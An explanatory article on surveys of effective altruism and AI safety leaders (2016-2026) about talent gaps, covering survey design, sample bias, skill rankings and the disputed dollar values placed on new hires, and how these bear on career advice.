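# Surveys of effective altruism and AI safety leaders on talent gaps, and their use as career guidance

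## Who was surveyed, and what were they asked?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and take the actions that do the most good with their time and money. Two of its central organisations are 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. From 2016 CEA held a yearly invitation-only meeting, the EA Leaders Forum, for a few dozen executives, researchers and large donors. Between 2016 and 2019 the two organisations ran four surveys of such people. They asked which skills were in short supply, whether a lack of money or of people held organisations back more, and how much in donations a good employee was worth. Some respondents worked on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. 80,000 Hours drew on the answers when it recommended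 careers.

### Direct work or earning to give

Someone who wants to help with a problem can work on it themselves (direct work) or take a well-paid job and donate much of the income (earning to give). Early effective altruism leaned towards earning to give. Benjamin Todd, who led 80,000 Hours, called this a serious mistake in the organisation's *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He argued that the movement had grown up around the question of where to donate, so it had looked for places short of money and found them.

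Todd's main evidence was that funding was about to grow faster than the supply of people to do the work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that might eventually give away $8 billion, was then granting only tens of millions of dollars a year and would have to pass $400 million a year to spend the money down. Most members who earned to give were at the start of their careers, and Todd guessed that their donations would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of direct workers that quickly. In AI safety, one of his examples, Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million that it estimated the remaining good proposals needed. Other wealthy donors were interested but doubted that there were enough researchers to fund. Todd thought higher salaries would do little, because the skills took years to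 acquire and few people wanted the work. He did not apply the argument to every cause. Cash transfers to the very poor could absorb huge sums, and groups campaigning against factory farming had keen volunteers whom they could not afford to hire.

In the same essay, Todd described the idea behind the surveys, which was to find out how short of people a field is by asking its leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had already asked 15 leaders of EA organisations about their most pressing needs.

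The meaning of "talent constrained" changed over the years. In 2015 Todd applied the term to a whole cause, which he said lacks a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. By November 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, he had a narrower definition that he said several organisations used. Under this definition, an organisation is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking the job than by earning to give.

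The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a charity pays a researcher $60,000 a year for work worth $150,000 to it. On the first definition it lacks researchers, since another $60,000 would do it far less good. On the second, the answer depends on what candidates could earn elsewhere. The researcher adds $90,000 after salary, so a candidate helps more by taking the job if they could otherwise donate $30,000 a year, but not if they could donate $200,000. Todd noted an awkward consequence of the second definition in a footnote. If one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and both hires would add equal value, the second organisation counts as more talent constrained merely because organisers earn less in the private sector. Two years later, in a podcast episode by Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on what the effective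 altruism community most needs*, he suggested dropping the term and naming the particular kind of person a problem lacks.

### The four rounds

Peter McIntyre wrote up the first round in 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?*, published in March 2017, seven months after the organisations answered. Robert Wiblin followed with 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), and Todd and Howie Lempel with 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). CEA took over in 2019. It compiled the questions with 80,000 Hours, and Aaron Gertler of CEA analysed the answers.

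| Round | Respondents | Response | Employers working on AI safety (respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 16 organisations | not given | MIRI, FHI, CSER, AI Impacts |
| August 2017 | 38 people | 86% | FHI (3), MIRI (2), CSER (1), AI Impacts (1), DeepMind (1) |
| June 2018 | 37 people | about two thirds | FHI (2), MIRI (1), CSER (1), AI Impacts (1), DeepMind (1), OpenAI (1), CHAI (1) |
| July 2019 | 33 people | 59% (33 of 56) | FHI (4), MIRI (1), CSER (1), DeepMind (1) |

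MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, studied other threats to humanity as well as AI. DeepMind and OpenAI are AI companies.

In 2017 and 2018, most respondents completed the survey at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, and 80,000 Hours emailed others to fill gaps. 80,000 Hours aimed to include at least one person from every organisation with full-time staff whose founders strongly identified with effective altruism. This rule suits AI safety poorly because much of the field's work happens at companies and universities whose founders did not identify that way. CHAI was absent in 2017 for this reason. Wiblin called DeepMind "a slightly odd inclusion"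 that year because the respondent had only recently left another organisation on the list. The 2018 survey also included some community leaders who worked elsewhere. In 2019, the survey went to the people CEA had invited to the forum, whether or not they attended.

In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) moved the meeting online. According to *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*, 30 people attended this Virtual Coordination Forum, which covered the movement's target audience and its relationship to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Leaders also answered survey questions that year. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd reports that the median respondent thought the community should aim to donate 3% of its capital each year. Elsewhere he described the 2020 results as unpublished, and no figures on skills appear to have come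 out. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* later put many of the questions from earlier surveys to 25 attendees of the forum's successor.

### The questions

The 2016 questionnaire offered six kinds of role: generalist researchers, web developers, managers, operations staff, marketers and administrators. AI researchers were not an option, so respondents could report a shortage of them only in the open comments. From 2017, respondents chose from a much longer list that included "Machine learning / AI technical expertise", once for their own organisation and once for the community as a whole.

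The 2018 survey asked "What types of talent will your organisation need more of" over the next five years, and told respondents to "Pick up to 6". A second question asked the same about "EA as a whole". The five-year horizon was new. 80,000 Hours explained that organisations tend to talk about their needs for the coming year or so, but people deciding what to train in have to think 5 to 20 years ahead. The 2019 survey kept the same wording.

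The totals show how many people put a skill among their top six, not how badly it was needed. A skill that every respondent ranked seventh would score zero. Rethink Priorities instead had respondents rate every skill on a scale from 1 to 7. One reader of the 2019 results also noticed that "need more of" can mean a large need or a growing one, and proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for each. Some of the movement in the rankings comes from changes to the list of options between rounds. In 2018, separate entries for setting priorities, forecasting and broad general knowledge replaced a single 2017 option that combined good calibration, wide knowledge and a sense of what matters.

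The question about whether organisations were short of money or people also improved. In 2016, organisations rated themselves on a single scale from 1 (predominantly talent constrained) to 5 (funding constrained), and averaged 2.1. The later rounds used a separate scale for each constraint, and in 2018 respondents averaged 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding on scales from 0 to 4. Many organisations put themselves low on both, which a single scale could not have shown. Respondents also estimated what sum would compensate for losing a recent hire, and those estimates became the best-known figures in the series.

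Wiblin, Todd and Lempel warned that many respondents answered hard questions quickly, and that the results "will often represent a gut reaction". In 2017, many respondents answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x instead of x. In 2018, some considered how a larger hiring pool would benefit their own organisation, although the question was about the benefit to the world. Some respondents also skipped questions. The least-answered question had 15 responses in 2017 and 18 in 2018, when the average was 25. More time to test the questions might have prevented some of these problems, but rushed answers are harder to prevent. Rethink Priorities gave people 30 minutes in 2024, and several still said that their answers might change if they thought for longer.

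### Whose views were they?

Critics worried more about who was surveyed. When 80,000 Hours (2017) announced the second survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Jacy Reese, who had taken part in the survey, sorted the respondents by the cause their employer served. Reese counted 14 for "meta" work (building the movement or comparing causes), 12.5 for the far future, 3 for global poverty and 1.5 for animals, with five people unaffiliated. Reese wrote that it was no surprise that such a group favoured meta and far-future work. Reese thought groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation and The Humane League belonged to effective altruism as much as MIRI or CSER did. Restricting the sample to organisations founded after the movement had formed also suited 80,000 Hours' own priorities.

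Wiblin defended the rule as a natural grouping and noted that the article listed every organisation, so readers could judge for themselves. He conceded that GiveWell, a large charity evaluator focused on global poverty, had too little weight.

Todd and Lempel tested this charge in the 2018 survey. They first recounted the answers with one vote per organisation, split among its respondents, and found that none of their conclusions changed substantially. The recount corrects for organisations with several respondents, such as Open Philanthropy with four, but not for organisations missing from the sample. So they also wrote to 20 people who worked at GiveWell or at charities recommended by GiveWell or its animal-welfare counterpart, and who had identified as effective altruists before taking their jobs, and 13 replied.

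Both groups compared the cost-effectiveness of four donation funds run within the movement. In the main sample, the median respondent rated the Long-Term Future Fund about 1.7 times as cost-effective as the fund for building the EA community, the animal welfare fund a tenth as cost-effective as the community fund, and the global health fund a twentieth. Among the poverty and animal staff, the median put the Long-Term Future Fund level with the community fund, animal welfare a third above it, and global health at a third of it. The smaller group's ratings were much closer together, but did not simply reverse the leaders' order. When the two groups were pooled, long-term and community work still came out well ahead. 80,000 Hours treated this as some evidence that the finding was robust, but acknowledged that leaders might share a mistaken view, for instance because they follow intellectual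 fashions or hire people who agree with them. The comparison is stronger evidence about where donations do the most good than about which skills are missing.

The dispute returned in 2019, when a commenter estimated that half of the respondents were based in London and nearly a third in the San Francisco Bay Area, and said that poverty organisations were conspicuously absent. CEA replied that the event's organiser, Amy Labenz, had made a long list with suggestions from outside advisers. Labenz, Julia Wise and Max Dalton then voted on each name, and Labenz made the final choice. They were looking for people who shaped the movement's overall direction. Dalton, who had become CEA's executive director, accepted that the staff's networks had probably biased the list. He thought the name "Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake, and said that readers should treat the results as the views of some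 people CEA had found it useful to bring together.

In partial defence of the 2019 leaders survey, Todd later compared its respondents with the roughly 450 people who gave themselves the top engagement score in a much larger open survey of the movement. The leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to long-term causes, and 48% of the highly engaged members named a long-term cause as their top priority. The questions differ, but the figures are close enough to suggest that the leaders were not alone in their priorities. Other members objected that the figures would also be close if people who disliked the turn to longtermism had drifted away or stopped calling themselves engaged, as they might have.

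The makeup of the sample affects the AI safety results in two ways. Respondents' views of what the whole community needs depend on how much of its effort they think should go to AI, so a group that favours long-term causes will tend to rank AI skills higher than a broader sample would. Their answers about their own organisations depend on where they work. Only seven or eight people in each of the last three rounds worked at the employers in the table, so one or two invitations could noticeably change the count. The 2018 sample had gained OpenAI and CHAI, but neither is among the employers named for 2019, so a change in demand for machine learning skills between those years may reflect who was invited as much as changes in the field. A single respondent is also weak evidence about hiring at a company like DeepMind.

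## Which skills did leaders say were missing, and how did AI safety rank?

In both 2017 and 2018, leaders named experts in government and policy most often when listing what the effective altruism community needed. For their own organisations, they mostly wanted managers, researchers who could work on many topics and, by 2018, operations staff, who handle tasks such as budgeting, running offices and hiring. Expertise in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, rose to third place on the community's list in 2018. The table shows how many respondents named each of the main skills in the two surveys by 80,000 Hours.

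| Skill | 2017: my organisation | 2017: EA as a whole | 2018: my organisation | 2018: EA as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning / AI technical expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Movement building and public speaking | 8 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
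| Biology and life sciences | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| People extremely enthusiastic about existential risk | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Philosophers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The "my organisation" and "EA as a whole" columns differ because a community can need people whom none of the surveyed employers would hire. For example, a policy expert might contribute most to AI safety inside a government department, but the listed employers included no government departments. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted members of the community to enter government, work on policy at outside organisations or start new ones. Conversely, seven respondents in 2018 wanted people who were extremely enthusiastic about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) for their own organisation, but none thought the community lacked them. 80,000 Hours suspected that most of the low scores arose because the community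 already had plenty of such people, especially philosophers.

The gap is smaller for machine learning. Only eight respondents in 2018 worked at the AI safety employers listed in the previous section, so at least three of the 11 who wanted machine learning expertise for their own organisation worked elsewhere.

The number of leaders who mentioned a skill doesn't measure how many vacancies there were. Open Philanthropy had four respondents in 2018, and all four could have named operations with the same post in mind. OpenAI had one respondent, who could add only one mention of machine learning however many researchers the company wanted. The totals don't measure shortages either, because a shortage also depends on how many suitable people want the work. Employers may want many generalist researchers and find them easily.

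Small changes between 2017 and 2018 mean little because the list of options grew from 19 to 23 and mentions for the community as a whole rose from 150 to 178. If machine learning had kept its 2017 share, it would have gone from 14 mentions to about 17, so roughly half of its rise to 19 came from respondents choosing more options. In 2018, hiring decisions depended most often on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and respondents put less weight on specific skills.

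The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) rescaled the 2018 figures before comparing them with its 2019 results. It multiplied each count by 33/38 to allow for its smaller sample, although 80,000 Hours gives 37 respondents for 2018, and by 351/308 because respondents named more skills in 2019. These corrections nearly cancel out. AI and policy each had 30 mentions in 2018 when both columns are added together. Neither was among the four largest rises CEA listed, of six to eight mentions, or the four largest falls, of five to 16, so each must have had between about 25 and 36 mentions in 2019. CEA wrote that demand for policy experts remained high, while operations fell furthest. Some respondents thought the movement was already focusing too heavily on AI. One complained of overfunding and of people growing frustrated because they had trouble contributing.

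### What was an AI safety researcher worth?

The 2018 survey also covered jobs at places that could not answer it themselves. Eighteen people estimated how much Open Philanthropy "should be willing to pay today to immediately add someone to the community" who matched one of five descriptions.

| Person able to get, or about to start | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
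| AI technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5m | $3.29m | $8.2m |
| AI-related job as a senior security staffer in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5m | $11.83m | $21.5m |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI | $190,000 | $1.43m | $3.95m | $10m |
| Master's in public policy in China, with good Chinese | $70,000 | $1m | $2.13m | $5.9m |
| Research on biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6m | $3.8m |

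80,000 Hours published the row for the government official without a label, but the order of the jobs in the question shows which row it is. The median values for the official and the technical researcher were the same, and more than twice the median for the biological risk researcher. The mean for the official was nearly five times the median because a few respondents gave very large sums. Answers for the other jobs also varied widely. The 90th-percentile answer was more than 50 times the 10th-percentile answer for AI strategy research, and 23 times for technical research.

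Some of this disagreement may reflect different assumptions about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, rather than different views about AI. 80,000 Hours warned that the answers depended on these assumptions. Some respondents may have assumed the payment would come out of that year's grants for long-term causes. Others may have been thinking of the last dollars Open Philanthropy would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. A respondent who thought those last dollars would do little good would name a higher price for the same researcher. The question also concerned people who could already get these jobs, so the sums are far too high for a student who might not qualify even after years of training.

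### Technical researchers

The profiles 80,000 Hours later gave for AI safety were much narrower than the survey's options. They were machine learning researchers who could define the field's direction, operations staff, policy experts, and strategy researchers who could make progress without settled methods. A strategy researcher might study how governments should prepare for advanced AI, and would first have to work out which questions matter. Respondents in 2017 had valued this kind of judgement highly, and the combined option for calibration and wide knowledge topped that year's list, with 20 and 21 mentions. 80,000 Hours took this option to mean people who can combine many kinds of information into a practical recommendation, with the right degree of confidence, and explain it so that others can check it.

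Employers did not necessarily want researchers who would define the field. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, reports on 31 interviews with researchers, leaders and funders. MATS is a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The paper sorts researchers into three types. Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory and experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing direction. Amplifiers understand the research but do most good by managing people and projects or communicating.

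Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, since most of these organisations existed to pursue their founder's idea. Those approaching 20 staff prioritised Amplifiers. Few employers wanted Connectors without a strong record, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become Connectors. One interviewee said that new ideas "would have to be really good", because many people were already proposing bad ones.

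80,000 Hours and these employers could both have been right. Someone who opens up a new line of research may do a great deal for the field, but an organisation that already has its own has little reason to hire that person. A survey of employers will therefore tend to miss the field's need for such people.

By late 2025, employers were more worried about a shortage of senior staff. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and found that technical organisations lacked people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hired people who needed little supervision and turned away promising juniors even when they had the money to hire them. They relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted because they had no time to correct a bad hire. A respondent to CEA's survey had described the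 same problem in 2019, saying that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

Two other groups of employers gave compatible answers. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that more than ten hiring managers wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently. BlueDot's courses were also the first choice for gaining skills among the 38 heads of organisations whom Todd and Conor Barnes surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), ahead of the Talos Fellowship (which trains people for European AI policy) and MATS. But an introductory course alone will not produce the senior people Teichman's interviewees wanted.

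Teichman's interviewees expected AI to change their needs further. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed code and corrected it. Organisations expected to want fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also thought that Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the Iterators' experiments. This would reverse the 2024 preference for Iterators, but it is a forecast by a small group. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the three types still made sense but that the emphasis was shifting.

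Information security, the work of protecting computer systems and data from intruders, was not a survey option in 2017 or 2018. It came first in 2023, when Justen, Base and Li of CEA asked 54 AI safety experts which groups the field should try harder to reach. Academics in machine learning or computer science came next, along with promising doctoral students in machine learning. Only 19 experts replied, and the organisers described them as well known to experienced CEA staff. Job advertisements provide some support for the emphasis on security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills. It also warns that AI's growing ability in cybersecurity makes future demand hard to predict.

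### Policy experts

Policy is the most persistent need in these surveys. In the 2023 survey, governance experts ranked current policymakers second, behind security specialists, and technical researchers ranked them joint third. In the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum survey, published in January 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 25 leaders valued government and policy expertise highly and disagreed about it less than about most other skills.

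Teichman's interviewees said many candidates for policy jobs had strong technical skills but did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how policy was made. Candidates could learn much of this only by working in or near government. They also needed to explain technical matters to non-experts, build relationships with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories. Rules on citizenship and security clearance, and the need to live in Washington or Brussels, narrow the pool further.

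Evidence about particular employers is much weaker. Teichman interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public, up-to-date information on what governance organisations wanted. It suggests, based on unpublished data, that they most need experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Leaders have agreed since 2017 that the community needs policy experts, but the surveys do not establish which jobs those experts should take.

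### Managers and generalists

Management was near the top of both early rankings. In 2024, leadership and strategy came first, with an average rating of 6.8 out of 7. Media experience and other kinds of management also scored well. Most technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training came last at 3.0.

These ratings do not show that AI safety had enough technical researchers. Rethink Priorities asked about the whole effective altruism movement, and CEA had chosen the attendees with a particular focus on decisions about its brand and funding. The median respondent still expected a committed doctoral student from one of the top three machine learning programmes to have three times the lifetime impact of the typical attendee at the movement's main conferences, and no other group was rated higher. A shorter version of the survey, sent to a wider set of organisations, drew only seven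 replies, too few to show whether the attendees were typical.

Some people who run AI safety training programmes argue that the field now trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with about 300 in programmes for other work. They thought generalists, such as programme managers, founders, grantmakers and assistants to senior leaders, were the hardest people to find.

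Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people work as researchers in AI safety and a few hundred in other roles, so the proportions in training are fairly close to those in existing jobs and do not alone prove a mismatch. Their account of recruitment is stronger evidence. They said research posts often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts drew hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who met the core requirements. They based this account on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know, and published it to announce a new programme for generalists.

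How people enter the field could help explain the difference. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and select mainly for research ability, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Employers then treat a fellowship as proof that someone knows the field and cares about it. Someone who would be an excellent project manager but is only a good researcher may never get a fellowship. Those who do get one have a reason to stay in research, even if another job would suit them better.

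The apparent size of the shortage depends partly on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation counted applicants as qualified only if they already knew a fair amount about AI safety. A reader who managed operations at a think tank objected that a good project manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks, and that management was much harder to teach. One of the programme's organisers replied that managers at small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers to AI safety can take months to learn enough to make them well. If the reader is right, some of these employers could hire experienced managers and teach them about AI.

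## Why did leaders value one hire at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars?

The sums in the previous section were for people who would be new to the community. In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders about colleagues they already had. In 2018 it asked, in effect, what payment today would make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for anyone for the next three years. Leaders answered once for a senior hire, such as a director of research or even a founder, and once for a junior hire, such as a research assistant or events organiser.

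| | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1m | $3m | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $8.2m | $7.4m | $1.3m | $1.05m |
| 90th percentile | $19m | $20m | $1m | $3.21m |

Leaders' answers varied widely. In 2018, nine of the 27 wanted $10 million or more for a senior hire, and the 90th-percentile answer was over 50 times the 10th-percentile answer for both kinds of job. The 2017 averages in the table come from the 2018 report, but 80,000 Hours originally put them at $7.6 million and $1.2 million. The original senior average would have been $3.6 million without one extreme answer, which must have been around $100 million. 80,000 Hours checked that answer and concluded that it was not an error.

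The medians are less sensitive to such answers, but they are not very stable either. From 2017 to 2018, the median for senior hires tripled while the average fell. The wording of the question had changed slightly. In 2017 leaders imagined being unable to hire the person for another three years, and in 2018 they imagined that the person had to stop work. The respondents were also not all the same people, and some may have had the published 2017 figures in mind.

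Two other questions served as a check on these valuations. In 2018, leaders rated talent constraint at 2.8 and funding constraint at 1.5, close to the previous year's 2.6 and 1.1. In 2017, 18 leaders also estimated how much more good they would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice the pool of applicants after adjusting for quality. The averages were 28% and 49%. 80,000 Hours weighted these averages by each organisation's budget, so a single GiveWell respondent could account for a fifth of the result. The unweighted averages were 36% and 48%.

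In both checks, leaders valued people above money, but neither check supports a particular dollar value for a hire. Leaders rated doubling the applicant pool as less than twice as valuable as doubling the budget, and nobody knows what it would cost to double the pool. The answers also came from the same group of leaders, who could have overrated their staff on every question.

### The last hire and the next one

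Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that organisations that valued hires so highly were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*. Its main point was that leaders had given the ex post value of a hire, which is the value of someone the organisation has already found, trained and learned to trust. A job seeker needs the ex ante value, which is what an organisation can expect from a hire before it knows who will apply or how well they will do.

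A recruit who turned out well can be worth much more than the next recruit's expected value. Suppose half of an organisation's recruits turn out well and each add $900,000 over three years, while the other half each cost $100,000 more than they contribute. A leader who thinks of a recruit who stayed and did well will answer $900,000, but the next recruit's expected value is only $400,000, before subtracting the cost of finding them.

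Small organisations also have trouble absorbing new people. Most in the survey had fewer than 30 staff, and 80,000 Hours suggested thinking of them as having a few hiring slots a year. A better person in one of those slots is worth a lot, but once the slots are full, other good applicants have to look elsewhere. A bad hire can demoralise a team and undo the work of several good hires, which makes managers cautious. Running the search and training the recruit also take managers' time away from work such as making grants or meeting officials.

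80,000 Hours asked some leaders in 2017 why their organisations didn't solve their hiring problems by raising pay. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would expect the same rise. Another thought the hard part was training people and coming to trust them, and a third said there were hardly any qualified people. A few did want to raise pay or spend more on recruiting.

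### Four explanations for the high figures

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours returned to the question in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* It started from a hire's value-add, which is the extra good the employer can do because of the hire, minus the person's salary, the managers' time they use and any other costs of hiring them. If someone else would otherwise have taken the job, that person's value-add must be subtracted too.

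On this definition, one hire could be worth millions of dollars. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to its recommended charities. If a new researcher made its recommendations 3% better, that would be worth $9 million over three years. After subtracting $1 million a year for managers' time and $100,000 a year for salary, more than $5 million would be left. This kind of calculation works for GiveWell because the amount donors give on its advice is known, whereas an AI safety research group has no comparable total.

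80,000 Hours nevertheless thought it likely that mistakes had pushed the figures up. Most respondents seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. If someone had really offered them the money, they might have taken it, or wrongly refused it. Losing a colleague is easy to picture, but it takes longer to think of how a team would adjust or how it would use several million dollars. Leaders may also have forgotten that the loss would free their own time, or wanted their teams to look good. Other errors could have pushed the figures down. A leader might name a low figure to avoid discouraging donors, or overlook the chance that a junior recruit would later become a manager and make further hiring easier.

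A high value could also be correct if candidates differ greatly in how much they add. Suppose each hire takes $100,000 of managers' time a year, and three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year after subtracting their pay. Once the managers' time is also subtracted, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but adds five times as much. The weakest produces two thirds as much as the best and may look well qualified, but the organisation gains nothing by hiring them.

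The cost of the search also widens the gap. In the same article, 80,000 Hours supposed that a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000. Over three years, the best candidate in the example adds $150,000, which covers that cost, but the runner-up adds only $30,000. So an organisation could want $150,000 to part with its last recruit for three years and still decide against a new hiring round, because it expects to find only someone like the runner-up. But the example explains this pattern better than it explains the size of the leaders' figures, since a senior hire would have to add $1 million a year to be worth $3 million over three years.

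80,000 Hours cited claims that researchers' output varies a hundredfold, and pointed out that the differences between candidates are largest at the top. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best and second-best of 100 people differ by about as much as the 36th and the 50th. But an employer can see only part of this difference before hiring.

Rethink Priorities asked about this more directly in 2024. On average, leaders valued hiring their first choice rather than their second at about $89,000 for a junior job and $455,000 for a senior one. They valued filling the job rather than leaving it empty at $272,000 for a junior job and $1.45 million for a senior one. By these estimates, the second choice would be worth roughly two thirds as much as the first. All four figures are well below the averages from 2017 and 2018, partly because the older question was about an existing employee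 being unable to work for anyone for three years, and it did not account for a replacement. For junior jobs, the median value of the second choice was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might only just cover the full cost of a hire. This fits the explanation of why organisations turn away good runners-up, but respondents found the questions particularly hard, and the answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude.

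Easy fundraising could produce high figures even if the hires were not exceptional. 80,000 Hours had asked for a sum paid to the respondent's own organisation. If that organisation can already raise all the money it can use, extra donations do little for it, so its leader would want a lot of money in exchange for any useful hire. Suppose a hire does as much good as $300,000 given to a charity that badly needs money, but each extra dollar does only a tenth as much good at the leader's own organisation. The leader would then answer $3 million. Respondents could have imagined giving the surplus to better causes, but the question did not prompt them to. In this case a donor could give elsewhere, so the $3 million figure would not be an argument against earning to give.

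This explanation also means that the dollar value of a hire depends on how much money is available. In 2021 Todd estimated for 80,000 Hours that donors had committed around $46 billion to effective altruism, and that this money had grown faster than the number of people. A large part belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. With less money available, each dollar does more good, so the same employee is worth fewer dollars. Todd roughly valued one community member's labour at $50,000 to $500,000 a year, or up to $1.5 million over three years. The junior medians fall within that range. The 2018 senior median is twice the upper end, although senior staff are not typical members.

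The last explanation is that keeping someone avoids the cost of replacing them. If a hiring round costs $100,000, this would explain less than a quarter of the 2018 junior median and about 3% of the senior one. The true cost could be much higher, because search, selection and training can take over a year, and an organisation that chooses badly has to start again. But Todd wrote in the comments on 80,000 Hours' October post that he did not think the cost of hiring was the main reason for the high figures.

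80,000 Hours thought that all four explanations played some part but could not say how much each contributed. Readers would need to know this before acting on the figures. If candidates differ greatly, people choosing a career have a reason to find out whether they are unusually suited to the work. If easy fundraising is the main cause, donors should look for organisations with less money. If hiring costs are the main cause, people already in good jobs have more reason to stay.

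### Should someone with a job offer use these figures?

In the October post, 80,000 Hours wrote that the figures were most relevant to someone with an offer from one of these organisations who was choosing between the job and an alternative such as earning to give. A commenter called Alex, who had worked on recruitment for an employer outside the movement, objected that even this person should use the lower ex ante figure. When an organisation makes an offer, it has only assessed the candidate. It still has to train them and build trust, and they may turn out to be a poor fit. The organisation avoids all of this if the candidate earns to give, so each new reason why hiring was expensive was also a reason to prefer donating.

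Robert Wiblin, who had written the survey question, replied that he had meant "most relevant" in comparison with people who could never work at these organisations. He accepted that the figures were not quite right for someone with an offer, and guessed that the organisation would already have incurred about half the hiring costs by then. He also argued that donations meant to fund new staff would lead to the same hiring costs, so the costs would cancel out. Alex thought that an organisation already growing as fast as its managers could handle would be more likely to raise salaries, advertise or pass the money on than to spend it on new staff. 80,000 Hours added a line to the post saying that the figures would be too high even for someone with an offer.

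Todd suggested a simple model to explain why organisations that value hires so highly still hire slowly. If an organisation produces $10 million of value a year and one more hire would add $1 million, the hire is worth having, but senior managers may have something better to do than recruit. Alex answered that the hire is then not worth $1 million to the world. If managers could have produced $950,000 in the time spent on hiring, the hire adds only $50,000, and a candidate who could do more good than that by donating should keep earning to donate. Todd agreed that the time hiring takes counts against taking the job, but warned that once all opportunity costs are included, everything except the single best action has a value of zero or less.

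Alex's point holds for anyone comparing the job with earning to give. How much it lowers the figures depends on whether leaders had already subtracted the value of their own time. The question included no instruction to do this. Todd expected that they had partly done so, but Alex doubted it.

Wiblin had asked about past hires because he thought leaders could judge them more reliably than future ones. If he had asked how valuable they had expected someone to be before hiring them, their answers might have reflected what they had learned since, and would only have appeared to be ex ante values. In reply to another critic in the same discussion, he conceded that this framing was "probably a mistake", because the values before and after hiring differed much more than most readers understood.

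### Two people later or one person now

80,000 Hours also tried in 2018 to measure how urgently organisations needed staff. It asked leaders to compare their last good hire with instead getting two people of the same ability some years later, and to say how many years' delay would make the two options equally good. The median answer was two years.

This implies a yearly discount rate, the rate at which a hire loses value for each year of delay. If the rate is r, two people in two years are worth 2/(1 + r)² people now. Setting this equal to one gives r = √2 − 1, or about 41%. The same leaders' median discount rate for donations was 16%. Three respondents answered six months, which implies a rate of 300%.

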